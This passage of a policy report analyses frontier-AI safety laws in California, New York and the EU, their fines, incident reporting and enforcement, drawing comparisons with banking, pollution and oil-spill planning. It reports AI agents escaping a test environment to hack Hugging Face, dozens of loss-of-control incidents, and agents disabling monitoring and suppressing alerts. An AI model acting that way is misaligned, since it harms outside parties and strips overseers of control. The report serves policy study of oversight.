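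No company scored above a D for existential safety in the December 2025 edition, The Independent reported, and the best mark in July 2026 was a D+. A change that small could reflect different reviewers or new research as easily as new law, and six months is a short time to judge a statute.

The EU Code's forecasting requirement has so far had no visible effect on Anthropic's voluntary policy or OpenAI's public framework. Neither document includes an estimate of when a model will pass the next threshold, although OpenAI has publicly named a target month for its automated researcher.

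## Who checks a framework, by when, and what a breach costs

A large developer in California or New York breaks the law if it fails to publish a framework, misleads people about it, doesn't follow it or doesn't report a serious incident. A developer that publishes a weak framework, describes it honestly and follows it probably breaks no rule. The EU's AI Office has better grounds for objecting to weak safeguards, and the European Commission can impose much larger fines, but the Commission's enforcement powers date only from August 2026.

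### Who reads the frameworks

No official in California has the job of approving a framework or judging its quality. Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents and must review those that developers send. It also receives summaries of the risks from internal use. The law doesn't tell it to review the frameworks, which developers post on their websites. The Attorney General can sue over a framework but first has to notice a problem, perhaps through a whistleblower, a journalist or the published text.

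New York is building more of an enforcement system. The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, will register large developers and receive incident reports. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and developers must register by 1 January 2027. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. The unit has an incoming leader and is still hiring. A levy on large developers will fund the state's oversight.

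But even New York's office will not automatically receive the frameworks. The text published by the New York State Senate lets the office consider requiring developers to submit them, along with other information that would help safety and transparency. The office could use this power to ask for more about planned systems, but it has no express power to reject a framework.

The two states could at least pool what they learn. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests passing confidential safety reports between states through a platform that financial regulators already have. This would help officials notice when the same risk emerges at several companies, but they would still have only the reports that the laws require.

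### What counts as a breach

Both states penalize the same four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with one's own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties. The penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so neither act sets a fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident or misleads the public.

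SB 53 penalises a company that doesn't publish a "compliant" document, so California's Attorney General could try to bring a case over a weak framework. The law also tells courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. If a company's framework only promised to decide later on every topic, a judge might agree that it contained no protocols. A framework with real but inadequate protocols would be harder to challenge. SB 53 prescribes no safeguards, so a court that fined a company for choosing a poor one would have to set the standard itself.

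The ban on misleading statements exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A company has to meet both conditions, so sincere belief in an absurd claim is not enough. The exception helps with planning because it protects an honest, reasonable forecast that turns out to be wrong. If OpenAI wrote that it expected a new monitoring method to work on its automated researcher, and had good evidence at the time, the method's later failure would not make the statement unlawful.

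The duty to follow one's own framework has no exception for good faith, though the penalty depends on how severe the violation is. OpenAI would be in breach, for example, if it wrote that it *would* use the new method before running the automated researcher and then ran the researcher without it. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to write "we expect to" instead of "we will", because others mostly can't enforce a prediction.

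### The incentive to promise little

Suppose one company writes that outside experts will test every model before extensive internal use, while another writes that it may consult outside experts where appropriate. Both then begin using a new model extensively after the same hurried internal tests. Only the first company has broken the law, even though the public faces the same risk from each.

Whether a company has breached SB 53 can depend on how its own framework is worded, as the first alleged breach shows. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. The model had reached the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity. According to Fortune, the safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research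 or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

If OpenAI's reading was right, it broke no promise. But it explained what the promise meant only when it released the model the promise was supposed to govern. A company has little legal reason to clarify a commitment in advance, because an unclear one is harder to breach. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies are writing the standards they are graded against, and that they seem not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The group campaigns on this subject and chooses which cases to publicise, so its cases suggest a pattern but don't show how often companies keep their word.

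Several pressures encourage companies to promise more, including SB 53's protections for whistleblowers. The law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the company has broken it. They can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has followed its framework. An employee who thought a company had no workable way to supervise its next system could therefore report this with some protection. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway.

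These protections don't cover disclosures to journalists. They also may not cover an engineer who builds an automated researcher but has no responsibility for safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law still applies. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. More importantly, an employee can report that a plan is inadequate, but the Attorney General cannot fine the company under SB 53 for the inadequacy alone.

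Reputation also matters, but a company that discloses an incident voluntarily can limit what outsiders investigate. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face hack, although state officials later said it had not been required to report it. The company also gave outside investigators some access, but Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine whether it had acted appropriately on what it knew.

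Competitors' behaviour can push a company to strengthen its safeguards or help it justify weaker ones. When one company publishes a detailed safeguard, customers and legislators can ask the others why they have nothing similar. That question has some legal force in the EU, where a signatory's framework has to be state of the art. In the United States, a company can just as easily point to a competitor that has weakened its commitments, as Anthropic did in 2026.

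### What the fines amount to

The maximum fines in the state laws are small for the companies they cover. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $75,000 a minute. California's penalty is up to $1 million per violation (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*), which is about 13 minutes of revenue at that rate.

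| Rule | Maximum penalty | Equivalent in OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, each later violation | $3 million | 40 minutes |
| New York, failure to file the registration statement | $1,000 a day | Less than one second for each day |
| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days |

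The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. A fine of 3% of that amount would be $1.5 billion, equal to 1,500 maximum penalties in California. The actual maximum would depend on which year's turnover the Commission used. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which might cost a company more than the fine.

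For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million state fine is about 17 hours of revenue. Because the maximum fine is fixed, it would hurt the largest companies least, and they are the most likely to build superintelligence.

Revenue is a rough guide to deterrence, since a company doesn't lose all its income when it delays one model. But if waiting a month for a safeguard cost OpenAI just 1% of that month's revenue, it would lose about $33 million. The maximum fine for breaking a promise to wait is $1 million, so a company that weighed only the fine against the lost revenue would break the promise.

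The fines could be larger depending on how courts count violations. Neither law specifies whether a company that runs a model without a promised safeguard for 100 days commits one violation or 100, and a court that counted each day separately could impose $100 million in California. Investors and customers may also react to a finding that a company broke a safety law. Even so, the fines seem better suited to making companies publish documents than to making them pause development, which is much more expensive.

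### Whether the 2026 breakouts were reportable

The state laws require a developer to report a "critical safety incident". California gives the developer 15 days after discovering the incident. From 1 January 2027, New York will give it 72 hours after it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

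Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident the same way. The table applies the definition to the Hugging Face hack of July 2026.

| Type of incident | Whether the Hugging Face hack qualifies |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury | No: no reported death or injury |
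| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No: far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | No: OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Debatable |

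The fourth type is the only plausible one. The law's exclusion for tests probably doesn't cover what the agents did, though OpenAI might argue that it does because it was testing their hacking abilities. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and KQED explains that OpenAI had told the agents to hack but had not told them to leave the test environment or break into another company.

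The other two conditions are harder to settle. Leaving a test environment isn't necessarily deceptive, even if it defeats the developer's controls. And the agents reached only five customer datasets, according to the Hugging Face statement quoted in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), so the damage was far from catastrophic. But the legal test is whether the behaviour *demonstrates* greater risk, and hundreds of agents had attacked an outside company for about two and a half days without OpenAI noticing. A company that took the danger of losing control seriously could reasonably have filed a report.

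Arnold and Llerena call the answer "far from clear", but state officials have been firmer. Besides the official who testified that the hack fell below the threshold, a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that these did not trigger the law either.

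A later disclosure fits the fourth type better. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If this happened in ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that their behaviour demonstrated materially greater catastrophic risk.

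The public may never learn whether OpenAI reported this to the state, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may share the reports with legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first yearly summary in 2027, but it must combine the incidents and remove names.

The reporting deadlines also depend on how well a developer monitors its systems. Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own tests. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can lawfully report later than one that monitors well. New York's wording has the same weakness, though it prevents a company from waiting until it is certain.

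For superintelligence planning, this gap matters more than the size of the fines. A near miss can reveal that a safeguard has failed while there is still time to replace it. Xinhua reports that OpenAI has told California investigators about more than 80 times it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If none of them caused an injury or involved the kind of deception that triggers reporting, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of them. The state obtained the figure through an investigation after the hack.

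### Enforcement so far

The Hugging Face hack led to a second accusation that OpenAI had ignored its own rules. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought one of the models appeared to have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. The framework requires OpenAI to have specific safeguards in place before it continues to develop such a model. Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, came to the same conclusion as Calvin.

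Even if they were right, SB 53 might not have applied, because OpenAI treats the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary policy, separate from its legal framework.

When the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI on 16 November, it relied on older laws. The title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance law, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and failed to comply with its own internal policies.

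The Unfair Competition Law carries a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. There are two named defendants, so if a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, less than half of one maximum penalty under SB 53. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misled customer as a separate violation. The older laws also let the state ask for orders that would change OpenAI's conduct and make it surrender profits, neither of which SB 53's penalty clause provides.

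The nuisance claim doesn't depend on OpenAI having promised anything, because it treats inadequate safeguards as wrongful in themselves. This goes further than SB 53, which explicitly leaves companies' duties under other laws in place. The complaint also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and cites OpenAI's pursuit of recursive self-improvement as a reason adequate safeguards are essential. If the state wins on this point, developers will find it harder to argue that losing control of a more capable model is too speculative to count as a catastrophic risk. But a judge would be ruling after an attack, on the safeguards OpenAI had at the time, and might not order any planning for later systems.

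OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The company also said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. The state disputes the last claim. It alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation, answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are accurate, they show how hard it is to check a company's account of itself even with a subpoena, a stronger tool than any SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services.

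By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, Euronews reported. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the EU's larger fines might not apply when a company first builds and tests an automated researcher.

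### Yearly reviews and a 3.6-month doubling time

The laws set their deadlines in months and years, while the systems they cover may change substantially within weeks. METR reported in November 2026 that the longest tasks AI models can complete half the time were doubling in length about every 3.6 months, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. If that pace continued for a year, the length would grow about tenfold (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.1).

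The table extends METR's trend over the intervals in the rules. This is an extrapolation, and the trend could slow down or speed up.

| Interval | What must happen in that time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | A developer reports a critical safety incident in California | 10% |
| 30 days | A developer publishes a changed framework and a justification | 21% |
| 3 months | A large developer sends the state a summary of internal-use risks | 1.8 times |
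| 12 months | A developer reviews its framework | 10 times |
| 2 years | The AI Office reviews the EU Code | About 100 times |

METR found that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours when the answers were easy to check. A company that reviewed its framework that month might have such a model in mind. By the next compulsory review, the figure would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The comparison has limits, because METR's tasks mostly involve software and the models succeed at tasks of this length only half the time. A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't make a model ten times as dangerous. But a safeguard that relies on a person checking each completed task could become much harder to operate as the tasks grow from days to weeks.

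A developer in California or New York can review its framework early, and a good developer would, but neither state requires an early review when a developer's models improve sharply. The EU Code partly addresses this gap by setting triggers for one.

A company must publish a changed framework within 30 days of making the change, so the text seems to allow it to act under the new version for up to a month before anyone outside the company knows. A regulator could argue that the company must follow the published version until it publishes the new one. Without a clear answer, a company might drop a safeguard, begin using a more capable model internally and publish its justification a few weeks later.

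The next official reports will also come late for anyone trying to influence an automated researcher. California's first reports on incidents and whistleblowers are due from 1 January 2027, the day New York's law takes effect. New York's first report is not due until January 2028, two months before OpenAI expects to have its automated researcher. If METR's trend holds, models would by then be completing tasks that take people nearly 600 hours, or about 15 working weeks. A legislature that read New York's report and decided to require a plan would have almost no time to pass a law before March.

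Illinois's audits also begin too late. Large developers must have one every year, according to Morrison Foerster, but only starting on 1 January 2028. An auditor may then need most of the next two months just to understand how a company works.

The audits could still correct some weaknesses of self-reporting. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot establish whether a company is safe, because many important details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to see non-public information, examine models that a company uses only internally, and judge its practices against industry standards as well as its own policies. If an Illinois audit checked only whether a company had followed its framework, it could find violations but would not assess whether the framework's commitments were too weak.

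Even a thorough audit could soon be out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, and they recommend further reviews after major changes or serious incidents. An auditor who examined OpenAI in January 2028 might accurately describe how it supervised the agents it had then. By April, an automated researcher could be doing much of those agents' work, and the next yearly audit might not be due until 2029.

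## Whether compulsory plans change conduct: evidence from banks, factories and oil companies

Legislators who require AI developers to write safety frameworks assume that a company forced to write a plan will do some real planning and then behave differently. Governments have made the same assumption in banking, manufacturing and offshore drilling. Some companies in those industries changed their conduct, while others produced plans that could never have worked.

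Legal scholars call this approach management-based regulation. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described it in a 2003 article comparing three ways to control a risk. A government can tell companies what equipment or methods to use, limit the harm they may cause, or make them study their own risks and plan how to reduce them. The planning approach suits risks that companies understand better than officials do.

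Compulsory planning can work even if nobody has to carry out the plan. Companies may miss money-saving improvements because looking for them takes time and staff. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash's summary of a Harvard conference, explains that a compulsory search can uncover these savings. Managers then have their own reasons to act on them.

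Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favour management-based regulation for AI because the technology is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules. But they warn that good results are "never guaranteed", and that without continuing oversight companies may plan "in the most pro forma manner". Coglianese and Lazer had already pointed out that where officials know too little to set a standard, they may also know too little to recognise good management.

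| Regime | Duty | Deadline | Reviewer | Sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' "living wills" | Explain how the bank could go through an orderly bankruptcy | First plans in 2012, then yearly at first | Two federal agencies, acting jointly | Limits on growth, then forced sales | Regulators rejected five plans in 2016, and all five banks had fixed them by April 2017 |
| State pollution-prevention laws | Study the plant's use of toxic chemicals and plan to reduce it | Varied; every two years in Massachusetts | Varied | For failing to plan, not for ignoring the plan | Toxic releases fell faster for some years |
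| Offshore oil-spill plans | Show how the company would respond to a worst-case spill | Before using an offshore facility, with some leeway during review | One federal agency | A halt to operations | Approved plans failed in 2010 |

### Banks that had to plan for their own failure

Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires the largest banks to file resolution plans, or living wills. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, review the plans. The agencies can impose sanctions only if both find that a plan is not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy.

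The first banks filed resolution plans in July 2012. Two years later, the FDIC judged eleven firms' plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join that finding. The agencies first made such a finding together in April 2016, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Judgment on 2015 Domestic First Wave Resolution Plans* (2016). The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) names the five banks whose plans they found not credible: Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase, State Street, Bank of America and Bank of New York Mellon.

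The agencies had reviewed eight banks and found deficiencies or less serious "shortcomings" at all of them (Ryan, Alix and colleagues, *Agencies' Resolution Plan Feedback*, 2016). The five banks with deficiencies had until 1 October, less than six months, to explain how they had fixed them. Four succeeded, but Wells Fargo left two of its three deficiencies unresolved (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions*, 2016).

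In December, the agencies barred Wells Fargo from setting up international banking entities or buying non-bank businesses. CNN (2016) reported that if the bank missed another deadline at the end of March, the agencies would cap some of its assets at their September 2016 level, and after two years they could make it sell some of them. The bank fixed its plan, and the Federal Reserve (2017) announced in April that the restrictions had ended.

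This is good evidence that rejecting a plan can change what a company does. All five banks had filed plans before, but serious flaws remained until the agencies named them, set a deadline and threatened to restrict the banks' growth. Wells Fargo could also end its punishment by fixing the flaws, which gave it a reason to hurry.

Two other banks, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, avoided possible sanctions because the FDIC and the Federal Reserve disagreed about their plans, Lincoln Daily News reported. Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's. Grosshandler, Krimminger and colleagues (2016) explain in *Fed, FDIC, and “Not Credible” Resolution Plans* that the agencies could not agree on a joint finding for either bank. Citigroup benefited from a similar split in 2024, when the FDIC found a deficiency in its plan and the Federal Reserve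 found only a shortcoming.

Requiring banks to file plans every year also caused problems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended more time between filings so that regulators could review each plan and banks could use the feedback. It also warned that secrecy could undermine confidence in the plans, according to FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations*. The Federal Reserve has since published the agencies' 2016 assessment framework and their letters to individual banks, so outsiders can see what the regulators objected to.

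Satisfying a regulator doesn't prove that a plan would work, and the bank failures of 2023 were only a partial test. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic collapsed that spring, but none of them had to file a living will under section 165(d). Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had benefited from a 2018 law that raised the size threshold. A separate FDIC planning rule covered the banks themselves, but the government still had to improvise. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, and officials protected all deposits there and at Signature, including those above the insurance limit.

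Credit Suisse had resolution plans, including a living will that US regulators were assessing in 2016. When the bank failed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a publicly supported takeover by its rival UBS instead of carrying out the plan they had prepared. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, later concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative. Having the plan may have given officials more leverage in the negotiations, but it did not commit them to using it. The largest American banks, which face the closest reviews, have not failed since the law passed, so their plans remain untested.

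### Factories that had to plan but not to act

In the 1990s, 14 US states required manufacturing plants to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. The plants did not have to carry out their plans. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used the differences between states to test whether the planning had any effect, comparing changes in toxic releases at plants with and without a planning duty. The study covered just over 31,000 plants.

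The plants that had to plan cut their releases by more than the plants that did not. Coglianese and Nash, citing related work by the same researcher, put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds of toxic chemicals per plant. The plants that had to plan were also more likely to change their production to create less pollution. The effect had faded about six years after a state adopted its law. The first plans may have found the cheapest improvements and left little for later ones.

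Companies sometimes improve before a programme starts, so the choice of comparison group matters. Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary federal programme for metal finishers that attracted more than 300 firms. The firms had reduced their pollution, but many of the reductions came before the programme began. The same caution applies to AI companies, several of which expanded their frameworks before SB 53 took effect.

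Plants also reported their own releases, and they had to report a chemical only if they used more than a certain amount of it. EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on research the agency funded, attributes up to 40% of the reported fall in Massachusetts to plants dropping below these thresholds. A plant could do this without making its surroundings much safer. But the 40% is a share of the total fall in one state, not of the extra fall that Bennear links to planning in 14 states. It makes the size of the benefit from planning less certain, but doesn't show that there was no benefit.

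In *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) followed nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and found that state pollution-prevention programmes reduced yearly releases by 11% to 15%. The programmes ranged from technical advice and grants to filing fees. What plants learned spread to others in the same industry. Fees and penalties for not reporting also changed companies' behaviour, but only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

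Ranson, Cox and colleagues, in *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*, studied pollution-prevention projects at plants, whether or not a law had required the plants to plan. The average project cut releases of the chemicals it targeted by 9% to 16% in the year the plant introduced it. Changing raw materials had a large effect, but better inventory control had no detectable effect. A plant could therefore follow a plan made up of inventory procedures without reducing its pollution.

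### Oil companies' plans for a worst-case spill

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, passed after the Exxon Valdez tanker disaster, required offshore oil companies to plan for the worst spill they might cause. The Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that oversaw offshore drilling, had to approve each plan and could stop a company from operating without one. As written, the law was much stricter than the factory laws.

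BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which the agency approved in 2009, listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions among the wildlife to protect, though none of them live there. The national commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster found that BP had copied material from government websites, and it saw no sign that BP had checked whether the material applied to the Gulf. At a congressional hearing in June 2010, lawmakers pointed out that four other major oil companies had nearly identical plans, written with the same contractor. Some of the plans gave a telephone number for a turtle expert who had died in 2005.

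The plan's assumptions about equipment mattered more than its mention of walruses. BP claimed it had access to enough skimmers to recover more than 490,000 barrels of oil a day. When its well blew out in April 2010, it initially leaked about 62,000 barrels a day, roughly an eighth of that capacity, but the government estimated that skimmers recovered only about 3% of the oil. BP had calculated the capacity using a formula in the regulations, which counted a fifth of each skimmer's rated throughput, so it never had to show that the equipment could collect that much oil at sea. The industry also had no proven way to close a deep-water well quickly, and the oil flowed for 87 days.

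The sociologist Lee Clarke had described plans like this a decade earlier in *Mission Improbable* (1999). Clarke uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans that reassure people that an organisation can control a danger when there is little reason to think it can. People who write such plans are not necessarily lying. An organisation that must have a plan to operate will produce one, even when nobody knows how to carry it out. Clarke's examples include plans for cleaning up huge oil spills at sea and for evacuating cities before a nuclear war.

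After the disaster, regulators required any company that wanted to drill a new deep-water well in the Gulf to show that it could obtain equipment to cap and contain a blowout. This was harder to fake than the calculation the earlier rule had accepted. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had already announced a $1 billion containment system in July 2010, and the first permits followed in early 2011. The companies had just watched BP lose billions of dollars, so the rule may be only part of the reason they prepared for a blowout.

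### Which features went with real change

A legal power to reject plans is not enough to change conduct. The oil regulator could have rejected BP's plan and stopped the company from operating, yet it approved the plan despite errors that a marine biologist would have noticed at once. The bank regulators, by contrast, read the banks' plans closely enough to name particular flaws, then checked whether the banks had fixed them.

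The factories changed under much less pressure, probably because many of the improvements they found were cheap or saved money. A duty to plan may be enough when a company benefits from acting on its plan, but it is much less promising when the necessary safeguard is expensive. Many participants at the Harvard conference agreed that the largest environmental improvements depend on heavy investment or a different business strategy, and doubted that planning rules alone could bring these about.

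A plan for superintelligence would include both kinds of measure. Protecting a model from theft serves the developer's interests, so a compulsory review might be enough to prompt better security. Delaying an automated AI researcher until the company can monitor it reliably could reduce the developer's revenue and its lead over competitors. The evidence from banks is more relevant to that kind of commitment than the evidence from factories.

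EPA-funded research suggests that planning rules are most cost-effective when companies differ greatly and the size of the risk is uncertain and hard for officials to measure. Advanced AI fits this description well. But Bui and Kapon found that penalties changed behaviour only where regulators could monitor the result. The dangers that give a government the best reason to require planning may therefore be the ones where penalties work least well. The containment rule in the Gulf partly avoided this problem, because an official can inspect a capping device without being able to predict the next blowout.

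California and New York go further than the factory laws by requiring developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But neither state requires an official to review a framework, identify its flaws and set a date for correcting them, which is what led the banks to change their conduct. Coglianese and Crum argue that management-based rules for AI will need audits by regulators or other outsiders, and that riskier systems may justify requiring official approval of a company's plan.

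### How well the comparison fits superintelligence

Officials who review a bank's living will can learn from the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 and from hundreds of smaller failures, and they can judge the plan against established bankruptcy law. Nobody has ever supervised a superintelligence, so officials reviewing a plan for one would have no past failures to study and no agreed measure of success.

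Clarke argues that fantasy documents flourish in these conditions. Planners who lack relevant experience tend to rely on experience of something that looks similar. American civil-defence planners, for example, treated evacuation before a nuclear war like evacuation before a hurricane. An AI developer might likewise write that it will supervise a system far more capable than its staff the same way it supervises today's agents. The plan could be long, detailed and sincere, and a reviewer might have no evidence to refute it.

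However, a precedent does not guarantee a good review and is not strictly necessary for one. The Ixtoc I well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for more than nine months in 1979 and 1980, and regulators still approved BP's plan three decades later. No bank as large as JPMorgan Chase has gone through bankruptcy, but officials found specific flaws in its plan because they could examine parts of it in advance.

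A reviewer could also examine parts of a superintelligence plan. Researchers can train a current model to misbehave and see whether the developer's monitoring catches it. An auditor can ask how many people are working on the next monitoring method, or have the company demonstrate that it can shut down every copy of a model. These checks would expose a plan that relied on a failing method or on work that nobody had started. They could not show that the whole plan would control a system unlike any earlier one.

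To be honest, a developer might have to admit in its plan that it does not yet know how to control the system it intends to build. The oil companies had little reason to admit such ignorance, because they needed an approved plan to operate. AI developers would also be tempted to omit the admission if a law demanded a complete solution and officials accepted a confident description as proof of one.

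Bank regulators also had years to improve. Almost four years passed between the first living wills and the first joint rejections, and nearly five before Wells Fargo fixed its plan. If a similar process for AI began in December 2026 and moved at the same speed, regulators would first reject plans in September 2030, and the last company would correct its plan a year later. OpenAI expects to have its automated AI researcher in March 2028. Regulators could save time by copying what has worked in banking, but they might also have fewer chances to learn. Officials can revise the rules after a bank fails, but if a developer lost control of a superintelligence, nobody might be able to revise them.

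## Current proposals to strengthen the laws

Most of the 2026 proposals would give officials more information about AI developers or better ways to check it. Two go further. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint published in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let the US government reject a weak safety framework. A report published the same month by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would have officials plan how to respond if AI systems take over AI research. Neither would require a company to set out which safeguards a superintelligence will need and when the company will have them.

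### Measuring how much research AI systems do

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In its report responding to the letter, IFP notes that the frameworks required by California and New York cover models used inside a company, but the laws "do not require any disclosures specific to automated R&D" (research and development). A company can therefore comply without telling anyone how much of its research is done by AI systems.

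IFP lists figures that would help outsiders judge this, such as how often people review the systems' work and how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. It thinks the commercial and geopolitical risks of publishing most of these figures are manageable, but it does not want the law to require publication. This is a weak point in its proposal, because the company automating its research fastest has the strongest commercial reason not to disclose it.

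IFP supports several bills in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, from July, has disclosure duties much like those of the state laws: a public framework that covers internal use, confidential summaries of internal risks, and incident reports within 72 hours. The bill also goes well beyond disclosure. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, adds a new duty for companies to report any internal model that has shown, without prompting, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Officials would learn about such a model even if the company never released it, but only once it had the ability, by which time safeguards should already be in place.

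OpenAI also wants federal law to cover recursive self-improvement (RSI). Its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, would require each framework to describe how the company will "responsibly track progress towards RSI". Outside organisations would periodically assess the most advanced developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, would certify those organisations and use their findings to help policymakers judge "whether mitigations are keeping pace". The EU Code does not require this comparison between the growth of a danger and the readiness of the safeguards. But under the blueprint, officials would make the comparison, and a company whose safeguards had fallen behind would not automatically have to catch up or slow down.

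There is also no agreed way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary with the same title as the blueprint, Khan (2026) argues that a duty to monitor something nobody can yet define cannot bind anyone. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the measurements with the companies, which would also supply much of the data. Khan objects that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous".

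The objection is strong against any attempt to score how close a company is to an intelligence explosion, but weaker against the simple counts ARI prefers. Under ARI's blueprint, companies would file confidential reports every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change. The reports would cover quantities an auditor can check, including the share of computing power used for autonomous research and the share of AI outputs that people examine.

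If AI agents at one company write 10,000 pieces of research code in a quarter and people examine 2,000, the review rate is 20%. If the agents write 40,000 in the next quarter and the same staff still examine 2,000, the rate falls to 5%. Officials would see human oversight shrinking before anything had gone wrong. ARI adds that no company should be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone. That encourages honesty, but it would also let a company report that nobody was meaningfully supervising its research and continue until some other rule stopped it.

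### Who could reject a weak framework

ARI's main proposal is to set minimum federal standards for frameworks. Government examiners would check whether each company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Accredited private firms might eventually help check compliance, but the government would always have to judge the quality of the frameworks itself. The examiners would work like the Federal Reserve teams that permanently supervise the largest banks. A similar process made banks improve their living wills.

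The blueprint would also close two gaps in the state laws. It would cover any developer, even a start-up with no revenue, that trains a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The minimum level of safety could also never be lowered. A company could still withdraw a promise that went beyond the minimum, but it could not rewrite its framework to fall short of it.

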